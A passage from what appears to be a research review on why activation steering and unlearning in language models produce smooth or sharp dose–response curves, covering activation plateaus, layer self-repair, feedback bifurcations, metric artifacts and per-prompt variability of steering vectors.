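In this example, N* is 16 without steering, about 28 at a dose of −1 and about 44 at a dose of −2, so each additional unit of suppression raises the number of examples needed by more than the last one did.

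### Steep curves without jumps

Both theories predict a continuous curve, with a limit on how steep it can be. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for each unit of dose, a concept's probability can change by at most a quarter of the difference between the highest and lowest M. In the "Today I feel" example, M runs from 0 to 2, so the limit is 50 percentage points. In the belief model, the limit is a/4.

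Bigelow and colleagues write about "phases" separated by a "phase boundary", which is the line where the log-odds are zero. The probability passes smoothly through 50% as the dose crosses this line, although the terms may suggest an abrupt change like water boiling. The text can still change suddenly, because a model that always writes its most probable token will switch from "Yes" to "No" at a single dose even though the probabilities change smoothly.

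The slope alone is also a poor measure of how sharp a curve is, because doubling the length of the steering vector doubles the slope per unit of dose. A better measure is the width of the transition divided by the dose at the midpoint. If the log-odds of a behavior at dose s are b − as, the midpoint is at b/a, and the fall from 90% to 10% takes about 4.4/a. The ratio is therefore about 4.4/b, which depends only on how likely the behavior was before steering.

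| Probability before steering | Starting log-odds b | Width of the fall, as a share of the midpoint dose |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 110% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 64% |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 32% |

A behavior that a model almost always shows can therefore seem unaffected by most doses and then disappear within a fairly narrow range, even if every unit of dose lowers the log-odds equally. Both theories predict that the log-odds start to fall at the smallest doses, while the probability still looks flat. If the log-odds barely moved at first and then dropped sharply, the cause would have to be something else.

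## Why do small changes inside a network often have no effect?

Small changes inside a network often have no effect because later layers shrink them before they reach the output. Researchers call a region of activations where this happens an activation plateau. Plateaus could produce thresholds that the softmax explanation doesn't predict, where log-odds hardly move at first and then drop. But most of the evidence for plateaus comes from distances between activations, which may be only weakly related to what a model writes.

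### How researchers measure a plateau

The basic method is to move an activation a little, run the rest of the network and record how far the output moves. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They took the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, A and B, and replaced A with a mixture:

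A + α(B − A)

At 50 values of α from 0 to 1, the researchers measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original position. For these dissimilar pairs, the activation barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew nearly linearly with α.

Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions" and that the path between them usually crosses a single boundary. They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The boundaries were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and sharpened during training. The curves were close to straight in untrained models, so models learn the plateaus. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

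Earlier in 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations in random directions in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They compared the next-token probabilities before and after using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, but it rose immediately when they started from artificial activations with the same average and spread as real ones. Without this comparison, the flat start would be weak evidence, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change and so looks flat at first even if the model responds steadily.

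*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to real activations also affected the model's output less than small changes to artificial ones built from sparse-autoencoder features. A steered activation is artificial too, so it might leave one plateau without reaching another.

Plateaus build up from layer to layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced them through GPT-2 Large and found that each layer made the flat parts flatter and the boundary sharper. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers froze the output of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Freezing the attention blocks, which carry information between tokens, made little difference.

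Layers that each respond gradually can together act almost like a switch. Suppose x is the position between two prompts, from 0 to 1, and each layer replaces x with x²(3 − 2x). One layer moves 0.4 to 0.35, but five layers move it to 0.03 and move 0.6 to 0.97. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer and about 7.6 after five. We would therefore expect edits in early layers, which pass through more layers, to have sharper thresholds than edits in late ones.

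### Are feature directions special?

Plateaus may exist because networks need to correct errors. A network probably represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and each active feature adds a little noise to others. A network that corrects this noise should respond more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push spread over several.

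Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating an activation a toward a direction d:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

Here d has length one and is at right angles to a. The activation keeps its length, so a longer vector can't explain any effect. The researchers rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The "plateau-breaking angle" is the smallest angle at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest response along each one and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two. The angle is therefore close to a midpoint, so it shows where the output changes but not how abruptly.

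At every angle, the output moved further along directions for wealth and gender than along random ones for most of the 30 prompts. The main test, however, compared single directions with mixtures of two. Let x and y be the two parts of a mixed push, each divided by the push that would break the plateau in that direction alone. The mixture breaks the plateau when

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the total size of the push matters. If p is larger, a push that mixes directions has to go further than a push along a single one. Across 318 pairs of difference-of-means directions for concepts such as languages, sentiment and verb tense, the median p was 2.30, compared with about 2 for random directions and other controls. p was also above 2 in five other models, and it fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the feature directions toward random ones.

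The evidence that feature directions are special is consistent, but the effect is small. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture also breaks it at 30° when p is 2, and at about 31.5° when p is 2.3. If each feature had an independent threshold, the mixture would have to reach 45°. The true effect may be larger, because a difference of means only approximates a feature. In a small network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were somewhat wrong. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect some general robustness unrelated to error correction.

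### Flat regions in the weights

Large changes to a network's weights can also have little effect on its outputs, which might help explain the flat stretches in weight interpolation. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) studied small image classifiers, most trained on handwritten digits. They found large regions of weights in which a network's outputs on a given set of images stay the same or nearly the same, partly because many units output zero for many images. Small changes to the weights feeding such a unit have no effect on those images. In one network, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far along the directions in which these regions extend as along generic directions before the outputs changed noticeably.

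These regions are convex, so a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A line from the original weights to the unlearned ones could therefore leave the region only once, and the dose–response curve would stay flat until that point and then change. But unlearning methods choose changes that affect the output, and Lanzillotta and Hofmann didn't test any of these methods. If an unlearning path is more like a generic direction, it would leave the flat region almost immediately.

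### Do plateaus cause thresholds in behavior?

The studies described so far mostly measured numbers inside the network or at its output:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Activations | Next-token probabilities; distances between activations |
| Janiak and colleagues | Activations | Distances; logits of the top predictions for three pairs of prompts |
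| Giglemiani and colleagues | Activations | Mainly distances |
| Shinkle and Heimersheim | Activations | Distances between activations and between logits |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Activations | Mainly distances; a few sample completions |
| Lanzillotta and Hofmann | Weights | Changes in the outputs of image classifiers |

None of these studies plots a behavior such as refusal against the dose. Janiak and colleagues came closest. They replaced one prompt's activation with another's after the first layer, and found that the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions jumped when the distance did. A plateau could produce a threshold in behavior only if the logits jumped this way. But people don't usually steer models by replacing activations. Xu and colleagues found that under ordinary steering, log-odds changed almost linearly at small doses, so plateaus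 don't always flatten the start of a steering curve.

The best evidence of a link to behavior comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They define a basin as a region where activations move closer together, relative to those in surrounding regions, as they pass through the layers. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they often found two basins along the refusal direction. Activations from an ordinary answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one, and activations from a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in the other. When the researchers pushed only the first token of the answer about the sky into the refusal basin, the model refused, and later tokens tended to lie in that basin too. This example doesn't provide a dose–response curve.

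Finlayson and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, a change they could measure in a single token. In their examples, the most likely next token switched from English to Chinese as the activation moved from one basin to the other. They then set the dose separately for each token so that its activation landed at the lowest point of the neighboring basin. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese, in tests on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages.

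| How the dose was chosen | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between the languages | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One tuned dose for every token | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Lowest point of the basin for each token | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best dose for each token, found by testing | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Using the basins to choose each token's dose closed about a tenth of the gap between the single tuned dose and the best dose on Wikipedia, and about two-fifths on other pages. The basins therefore give some information about the dose a token needs, but a single tuned dose does nearly as well. Languages may also be an unusually favorable case, since text is normally in one language or another, while traits such as politeness vary by degrees.

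### Do later layers cancel the change?

Small changes may also have little effect because later layers partly cancel them. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote. When they scaled up a layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion until the contribution reached about twice its normal size, then weakened. They suggest that this opposition is why steering often needs very large doses.

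If the next layer cancels a fixed share of a push, steering becomes weaker but has no threshold. With 40% cancelled, for example, a dose of 1 acts like 0.6 and a dose of 2 acts like 1.2. For the dose–response curve to start flat, the layer would have to cancel almost the entire push up to some limit. This is possible, since Patrawala and colleagues found directions in which the next layer cancels small changes almost completely. However, they scaled the model's own activity instead of adding steering vectors, and they measured the angles between layers' contributions, not behavior.

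Two other experiments followed a steering vector through the network. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) measured activations and found that the trace of an injected vector shrank exponentially over the later layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer, subtracted it at a later one, and measured the model's behavior. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the vector's effect on the task unless it came late in the network, around blocks 22–24 in a Qwen model and 18–25 in a Llama model. This suggests that the model doesn't quickly convert the vector into a change that lasts without it. But if the vector's trace has already shrunk by the time the full vector is subtracted, the subtraction overshoots, which might also remove the effect.

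### Self-repair after ablation

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for one that researchers have ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer can cause another to compensate. Attention layers consist of smaller units called heads, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the effect to two heads in GPT-2 Small. These heads normally make the model less likely to output a name that earlier heads have copied. Ablating the earlier heads left the two later ones with less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found imperfect self-repair in many heads of another model.

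Self-repair could produce a threshold if a backup held the behavior steady until the damage became too great. Full ablation can't show whether this happens, because it tests only one dose. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the dose in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers set the share of those neurons' signal, q, to values from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict:

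contribution = c + γq

The constant c doesn't depend on the dose. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the main neurons less as their signal weakens. Of the 81 testable components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The response leveled off only beyond full reversal.

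Counterweights of this kind weaken an intervention without hiding the effects of small doses. For example, if the main neurons contribute 4q to the difference between the logits for "true" and "false" and a counterweight contributes −q, the total is 3q. Removing half of the signal lowers the difference by 1.5q instead of 2q, and removing all of it lowers the difference by 3q instead of 4q. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must supply the right name. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. In the true-or-false task they measured logits, not written answers, and they acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. Still, a backup that switches on suddenly should have produced a bend in the curve, and they found little sign of one.

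### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also recover from steering partway through its answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them toward unrelated ones. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began answering a probability question by describing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 answers.

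Recovery was most common just below the steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100 for relevance. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive to recover.

The model probably doesn't need to detect the steering itself to restart, because reading the off-topic text is enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave that text to an unsteered copy of the model, the copy restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

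It is less clear why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, even though the steering continues. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, while the text that followed a natural correction scored 54.5. The wording of the correction may help keep the model on topic more than ordinary on-topic text does, or the act of correcting may activate something else in the model.

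Recovery of this kind is too rare to explain most thresholds. Even if every successful restart turned a score of 0 into 100, it would raise the average by only 3.8 points. Recovery might matter more when the prompt encourages it, because telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of successful recovery to 14.8%.

### When is a true jump possible?

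A true jump is possible when a system feeds its output back as input until it settles. In a single pass through a network made of smooth layers, the probabilities can change very steeply with the dose, but they can't jump. With feedback, a small change in the dose can make a stable state disappear. A simple example is a number x that is repeatedly updated by the rule

x ← x + x² + d

where d is the dose. At d = −0.04, x can rest at −0.2 or 0.2, but only −0.2 is stable: nearby values move toward it. At d = −0.01, the resting points are −0.1 and 0.1. They meet at d = 0 and then vanish. At any positive dose x keeps growing, and in a real system it would move to some other state. Mathematicians call this a fold. Just past it, x lingers near the place where the resting point used to be, for about 31 steps at d = 0.01 and 314 steps at d = 0.0001. After any fixed number of steps, x still changes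 continuously with d. The jump is in where x eventually settles.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found folds in a steered language model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. At each step, Jones averaged the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by probability, and fed the average back as the next input. The model settled into a repeating loop of text or changed chaotically, depending on the steering strength and the temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread over tokens. At some folds, a stable loop vanished. Jones used the theory to predict how long the model would stay near where the loop had been, and was right to within one pass around the loop in 42 of 48 tests.

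Two kinds of loop can also exist at the same dose. Jones found this for about 20% of the combinations of steering strength and temperature in one scanned region. In those cases, the loop the model reached depended on where it started, not only on the dose.

An ordinary chatbot picks one token at each step and adds it to a growing text, whereas Jones fed back a blend of tokens that replaced the previous input each time, after a fixed prompt. Jones's results apply more directly to newer methods that feed blended tokens back into a model. A chatbot that always picks the most likely token can still switch answers abruptly at a particular dose. But if it samples tokens according to their probabilities, the probability of any particular answer is a product of token probabilities that vary smoothly with the dose, so the share of refusals over many samples should also change smoothly, though perhaps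 steeply.

Image generators are closer to Jones's loop, because each denoising step starts from the picture that the previous step produced. Around 50 smooth steps can't create a true jump, but they could make the effect of a gradual change in the weights look like one. This might help explain why concepts disappear abruptly when image models are mixed with their unlearned versions, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

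## How much of a sharp threshold comes from the way it is measured?

Some thresholds come entirely from the scoring rule, which can turn a gradual change in a model's probabilities into a sudden change in its score. Averaging over many prompts can do the opposite and turn sudden switches on individual prompts into a smooth curve. A single curve of average scores is therefore rarely enough to tell whether a behavior fades or switches off.

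### Labels that flip at a tie

Suppose a slightly larger dose moves a model's log-odds of refusing from 0.1 to −0.1. The probability of refusal falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%, but if researchers record just the more likely answer, the result for that prompt changes from refusal to compliance. The same thing can happen when they record only an image classifier's top label, or use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, makes the general point that a score can pass smoothly through a cutoff while the pass rate jumps.

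Greedy decoding can also make suppression look more complete than it is. Most evaluations of unlearning still rely on it, according to *Leak@k* (2025). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of a Llama 2 model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter. The knowledge seemed to be gone under greedy decoding, but some sampled answers were correct. In another comparison, pairs of unlearning methods leaked equally under greedy decoding but quite differently under sampling.

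Counting labels can also hide a large effect. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), researchers steered models as they judged answers correct or incorrect. Each unit of dose raised the log-odds of a "correct" verdict by 2.39, while random directions of matching size had almost no effect. Between doses of −1 and 1, the log-odds therefore rose by about 4.8. For a question tied at dose 0, that would raise the probability of a "correct" verdict from 8% to 92%. But the share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points, presumably because most questions started far from a tie.

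### Counting any mention

Researchers sometimes count an answer as showing a concept if it mentions the concept even once, which can make suppression look weak. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and each one independently reveals the concept with probability p. The chance of at least one mention is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

The table compares this rule with a stricter one that requires three mentions.

| Chance per token | Average mentions per answer | Answers with at least one mention | Answers with at least three |
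|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99% | 88% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.02% |

Lowering the chance per token from 5% to 1% removes 80% of the mentions, but most answers still contain at least one. Under the stricter rule, the same change looks like nearly complete suppression. A plot of the share of answers with at least one mention would therefore barely change at the early doses, while a plot based on the stricter rule would drop steeply.

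Real tokens aren't independent. A model that has mentioned the Eiffel Tower once is more likely to mention it again, so mentions cluster in fewer answers and the any-mention score is lower than in the table. The score also depends on answer length. At 5% per token, a 20-token answer has a 64% chance of a mention, compared with 99% for a 100-token answer. If stronger steering makes answers shorter, the score can fall even though the chance per token hasn't changed.

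The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts. If 1% of a model's answers leak an unlearned fact, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

AI researchers have had a similar argument about model size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models but present in large ones, and which often seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the choice of metric could produce these jumps. As with verbatim recall, if all L tokens of an answer have to be right, accuracy is roughly p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right. For a five-token answer, accuracy is about 3% when p is 0.5, 17% when p is 0.7, and 59% when p is 0.9.

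"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can create a sharp threshold, using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but the improvement was smooth when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed correcting. Testing on more problems also showed that the small models performed above chance, where earlier tests had suggested no ability. Small tests can also make a behavior seem absent in a steering sweep, since a behavior that appears in 7% of answers has about a 5% chance of never appearing in a sample of 40.

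On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other requiring the top choice to be correct. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

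Schaeffer and colleagues show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't claim that every jump comes from one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their exam scores with their training loss. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of whether the model chose it. The Brier score, another continuous measure, began improving before that point but was still no better than the score for uniform guessing.

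These results are good evidence that the turning point isn't just an effect of labels. But the scores climbed gradually after it, so the turning point is a bend in the curve rather than a jump. A steering curve with that shape would have a range of useless doses, then a range that allows graded control.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found a different kind of jump by training hundreds of small models on addition with different random seeds. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add numbers longer than those in training and one of models that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token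 of the answer. They also reset the last layers of 80 copies of a small Qwen model and trained them further. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, these copies formed two clusters too, even when measured by loss.

A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, because others also appear in continuous measures and in the losses on individual examples. Continuous measures and per-example losses are also useful for checking whether a threshold in a dose–response curve comes from the metric.

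### Sudden switches inside a smooth average

Suppose every prompt switches abruptly from refusal to compliance, but each at its own dose, as in the earlier example with images. If these doses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, 16% of the prompts have switched by dose 3, 50% by dose 4 and 84% by dose 5, so the average compliance rate follows a smooth S-shaped curve. A set of identical prompts, each with log-odds of refusal of 6.8 − 1.7s at dose s, would produce the same curve to within about one percentage point.

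Psychologists know this problem from learning curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve.

Toxicologists have two competing explanations for the smooth curves they see when they poison groups of animals. In the individual tolerance model, each animal dies once the damage exceeds its own limit, and the curve is smooth because limits vary between animals. Probit analysis, a standard way to fit dose–response curves, is based on this model. In the stochastic death model, every animal has the same limit, and its chance of dying rises as the damage goes further beyond that limit.

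Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, tested whether death is random or depends on individual tolerance by giving beetles the same dose three times, about a month apart. If death is random, each dose should kill a similar share of the remaining beetles, whereas if tolerance varies, the first dose should kill the sensitive ones and later doses should kill a smaller share. Among beetles from unsprayed meadows, the three doses killed 53.8%, 18.9% and 6.7%. Among beetles from regularly sprayed fields, they killed 28.1%, 32.8% and 11.8%, perhaps because spraying had already killed the most sensitive ones. The meadow results point to individual tolerance, but only 37 beetles received the second dose and 15 the third. More detailed survival models also didn't clearly support either explanation.

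This test is much easier with a language model, because researchers can run the same prompt repeatedly under identical conditions. Suppose they take 100 prompts at a dose where half of all answers are refusals, and sample 20 answers to each. If every prompt has its own sharp threshold, about half of the prompts will give 20 refusals and the rest will give none. If every prompt has an even chance of refusal, almost all will give 6 to 14 refusals. Greedy decoding can't distinguish these cases because it gives the same answer every time.

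Researchers can also follow each prompt over the whole range of doses. Kinnunen, Humphries and colleagues developed a way to do this for cancer cells in *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally using threshold inhibition surfaces* (2024). They simulated four cell populations that responded to a drug in very different ways but had nearly identical average curves. In another simulation, most cells responded steeply, but the slope fitted to the average matched fewer than 5% of the cells. To avoid this problem, they plot the share of cells whose activity has fallen below a chosen level, such as 60% of its starting value, and repeat this for other levels.

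One curve could show the share of prompts whose probability of refusal has fallen below 90% of its starting value, and another the share whose probability has fallen below 10% of it. The two curves will almost coincide if the probability drops abruptly for each prompt, but the second will lag behind the first if it drops gradually.

Two clusters of prompts at a single dose are weaker evidence of switching, because prompts that each respond gradually could also form two clusters if they start with very different log-odds. Birtwistle, Rauch and colleagues (2012) showed in *Emergence of bimodal cell population responses* that this can happen with cells because they contain different amounts of the relevant proteins.

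A sharp average is less ambiguous than a smooth one, because it means almost every prompt changed within the same narrow range of doses. When probabilities are averaged instead of labels, as they were for the image models, each prompt's own response must also be sharp.

### Comparing whole outputs

Instead of choosing one behavior to score, researchers can look for sudden changes in everything a model writes. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, vary a setting in small steps and compare the text generated on either side of each point. One of their measures is equivalent to

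D = ½ Σ [P₁(x) − P₂(x)]² / [P₁(x) + P₂(x)]

Here P₁(x) and P₂(x) are the probabilities of text x on the two sides, and the sum runs over all possible texts. The researchers estimate this sum from samples. D is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if no text could come from both. D peaks where the output changes fastest.

In one test, models were asked whether a number was larger than 42, and the number was varied. An instruction-trained Mistral model produced a clear peak at 42, while the base models tested produced none. When the prompt was only a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizers represent the numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 up as two. The method can therefore detect a real change in the output that is unrelated to the behavior of interest.

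Arnold and colleagues varied numbers in prompts, sampling temperature and training time, but the same calculation would work for steering doses. A peak in D alone wouldn't prove that there is a threshold, because even a gentle S-shaped curve changes fastest somewhere. A better test is to reduce the spacing between doses. If the change is smooth and the doses are close together, halving the spacing divides D by about four. For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model refuses 60% of the time at one dose and 40% at the next. D is then 0.04. With half the spacing, the refusal rates are about 55% and 45%, and D falls to 0.01. If the refusal rate instead jumped from 100% to 0%, D would stay at 1 however close together the doses were.

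Some peaks come from a single odd setting. Arnold and colleagues compared versions of a model saved during training and found that the output sometimes changed sharply in one version and returned almost to normal in the next. They identified these cases by comparing the versions just before and after the suspect one. In a steering sweep, a peak might also mark the dose at which the text breaks down.

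### What a sweep should report

Researchers need to decide what counts as success before they start. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) recommends stating which properties the output must have, and reports that steering methods such as contrastive activation addition did worse under its standardized tests than in earlier work. To show whether a threshold is real, a sweep should then report:

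- Log-odds as well as labels. If the log-odds fall steadily while the labels jump, the jump comes from the readout. If the log-odds themselves stay flat and then drop, it doesn't. For long answers, where the first token may be a poor guide to the rest, researchers can estimate the probability of the behavior from repeated samples.
- A curve for each prompt, or at least the spread between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also counts the share of examples that steering moves in the wrong direction, which an average can conceal.
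- Closely spaced doses around the midpoint. Pinto requires at least five doses that cover a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. Of 25 sweeps from an earlier study, only one met this standard. Even five doses can be too few for a steep curve. With log-odds of 20 − 10s, for example, the doses near the midpoint should be about 0.1 apart.
- Several random directions of the same length as the steering vector. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured behavior by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. The real vector had much larger effects, but one random direction can't show how much such effects vary. Pinto uses at least five.
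- A coherence score at every dose, including the doses that the researchers leave out of the fitted curve.

Comparing settings also requires the whole dose–response curve. Pinto steered the same Qwen model as an agent and in chat. Depending on the dose, the effect on the agent ranged from ten times as large as the effect in chat to about 16% smaller.

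## Why does the threshold differ between concepts, prompts and settings?

The threshold differs because behaviors and prompts start from different log-odds and respond to the same dose at different rates. If the log-odds at dose s are b + a·s, the midpoint is −b/a, so it depends on both the starting log-odds b and the response rate a. Image models also lose different concepts at different doses, but experiments on language models reveal more about the causes.

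### Prompts that steering moves the wrong way

On some prompts, steering toward a behavior makes it less likely. Tan, Chanin and colleagues found such prompts for every behavior they tested in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which test for a single behavior. A question about short-sightedness, for example, might offer $10 now or $100 in a week.

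For each set, they computed a difference-of-means vector and added it to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Their "propensity curve" plots the logit of the answer that matches the behavior minus the logit of the other answer, against the steering coefficient. The "steerability" score from the first section is the slope of a straight line fitted to this curve. Because there are only two possible answers, the logit difference is the log-odds, so the slope corresponds to a.

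The slope varied widely between prompts about the same behavior. In several sets, almost half the prompts had a negative slope. The hardest behaviors to steer often had two clusters of slopes, sometimes with one cluster below zero.

Averaging across prompts hides these differences. Suppose three prompts all start with log-odds of −3 and have slopes of 2, 0.5 and −0.5. Their midpoints are 1.5, 6 and −6, so no positive dose will bring the last prompt to its midpoint. The average log-odds cross zero at a dose of 4.5, which is wrong for all three. A developer who subtracts such a vector to suppress a behavior would make the behavior more likely on some prompts, and a larger dose would increase it further.

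One reason the threshold differs is that a vector can affect something besides the intended behavior. Tan and colleagues randomized whether the answer matching the behavior was A or B, so that the vector wouldn't just represent a letter. Even so, prompts with one letter often responded more strongly than prompts with the other, and the favored letter differed between behaviors. In sets with yes-or-no answers, steering usually worked better when the matching answer was "Yes".

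This kind of bias could explain why almost half of the prompts move the wrong way. Suppose each unit of dose adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the matching answer and, separately, 0.5 to the log-odds of answering B. The slope is then 0.8 when the matching answer is B and −0.2 when it is A. These biases accounted for much of the variation between prompts for some behaviors, but left most of it unexplained for others.

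Tan and colleagues found that how well a behavior could be steered depended more on the behavior than on which of their two models they used. The rank correlation between the models' slopes was 0.77. But two models are a small sample. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found substantial variability.

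### Which behaviors steer reliably?

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined why some behaviors are easier to steer than others by steering Llama 2 7B Chat toward 36 behaviors from the same collection. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test prompts, and the share for individual behaviors ranged from 3% to 50%. Two properties of the training examples predicted how well a steering vector would work.

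One reason the threshold differs between concepts is how much the training examples agree. Each training pair contains the same question twice, once with the answer that matches the behavior and once with the other answer. The steering vector is the average difference in activations across 250 pairs. Braun measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Behaviors with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer prompts where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

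The other is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun projected the activations onto the line between the groups' averages and calculated

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups on this line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a cutoff halfway between them misclassifies about 31% of activations when d′ is 1 and 2% when it is 4. Behaviors with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

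Part of the difference in effect size may come from the dose. The average of two equally long differences is as long as each of them if they point the same way, but only 71% as long if they are at right angles. Braun mostly used a multiplier of 1 without adjusting for length, so behaviors with conflicting examples tended to get a smaller dose. This can't explain why some prompts moved the wrong way, because a slightly longer vector in the same direction should move those prompts further the wrong way.

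These predictors may not carry over to written answers. Bas and Novak found that the gap between positive and negative examples didn't predict steering in open-ended writing, although they didn't divide the gap by the spread as d′ does. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested one model and one steering method, using only multiple-choice questions. They are also unsure whether the results apply to methods that do more than add a fixed vector, such as the one Marshall and colleagues developed for refusal.

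### How often does steering succeed?

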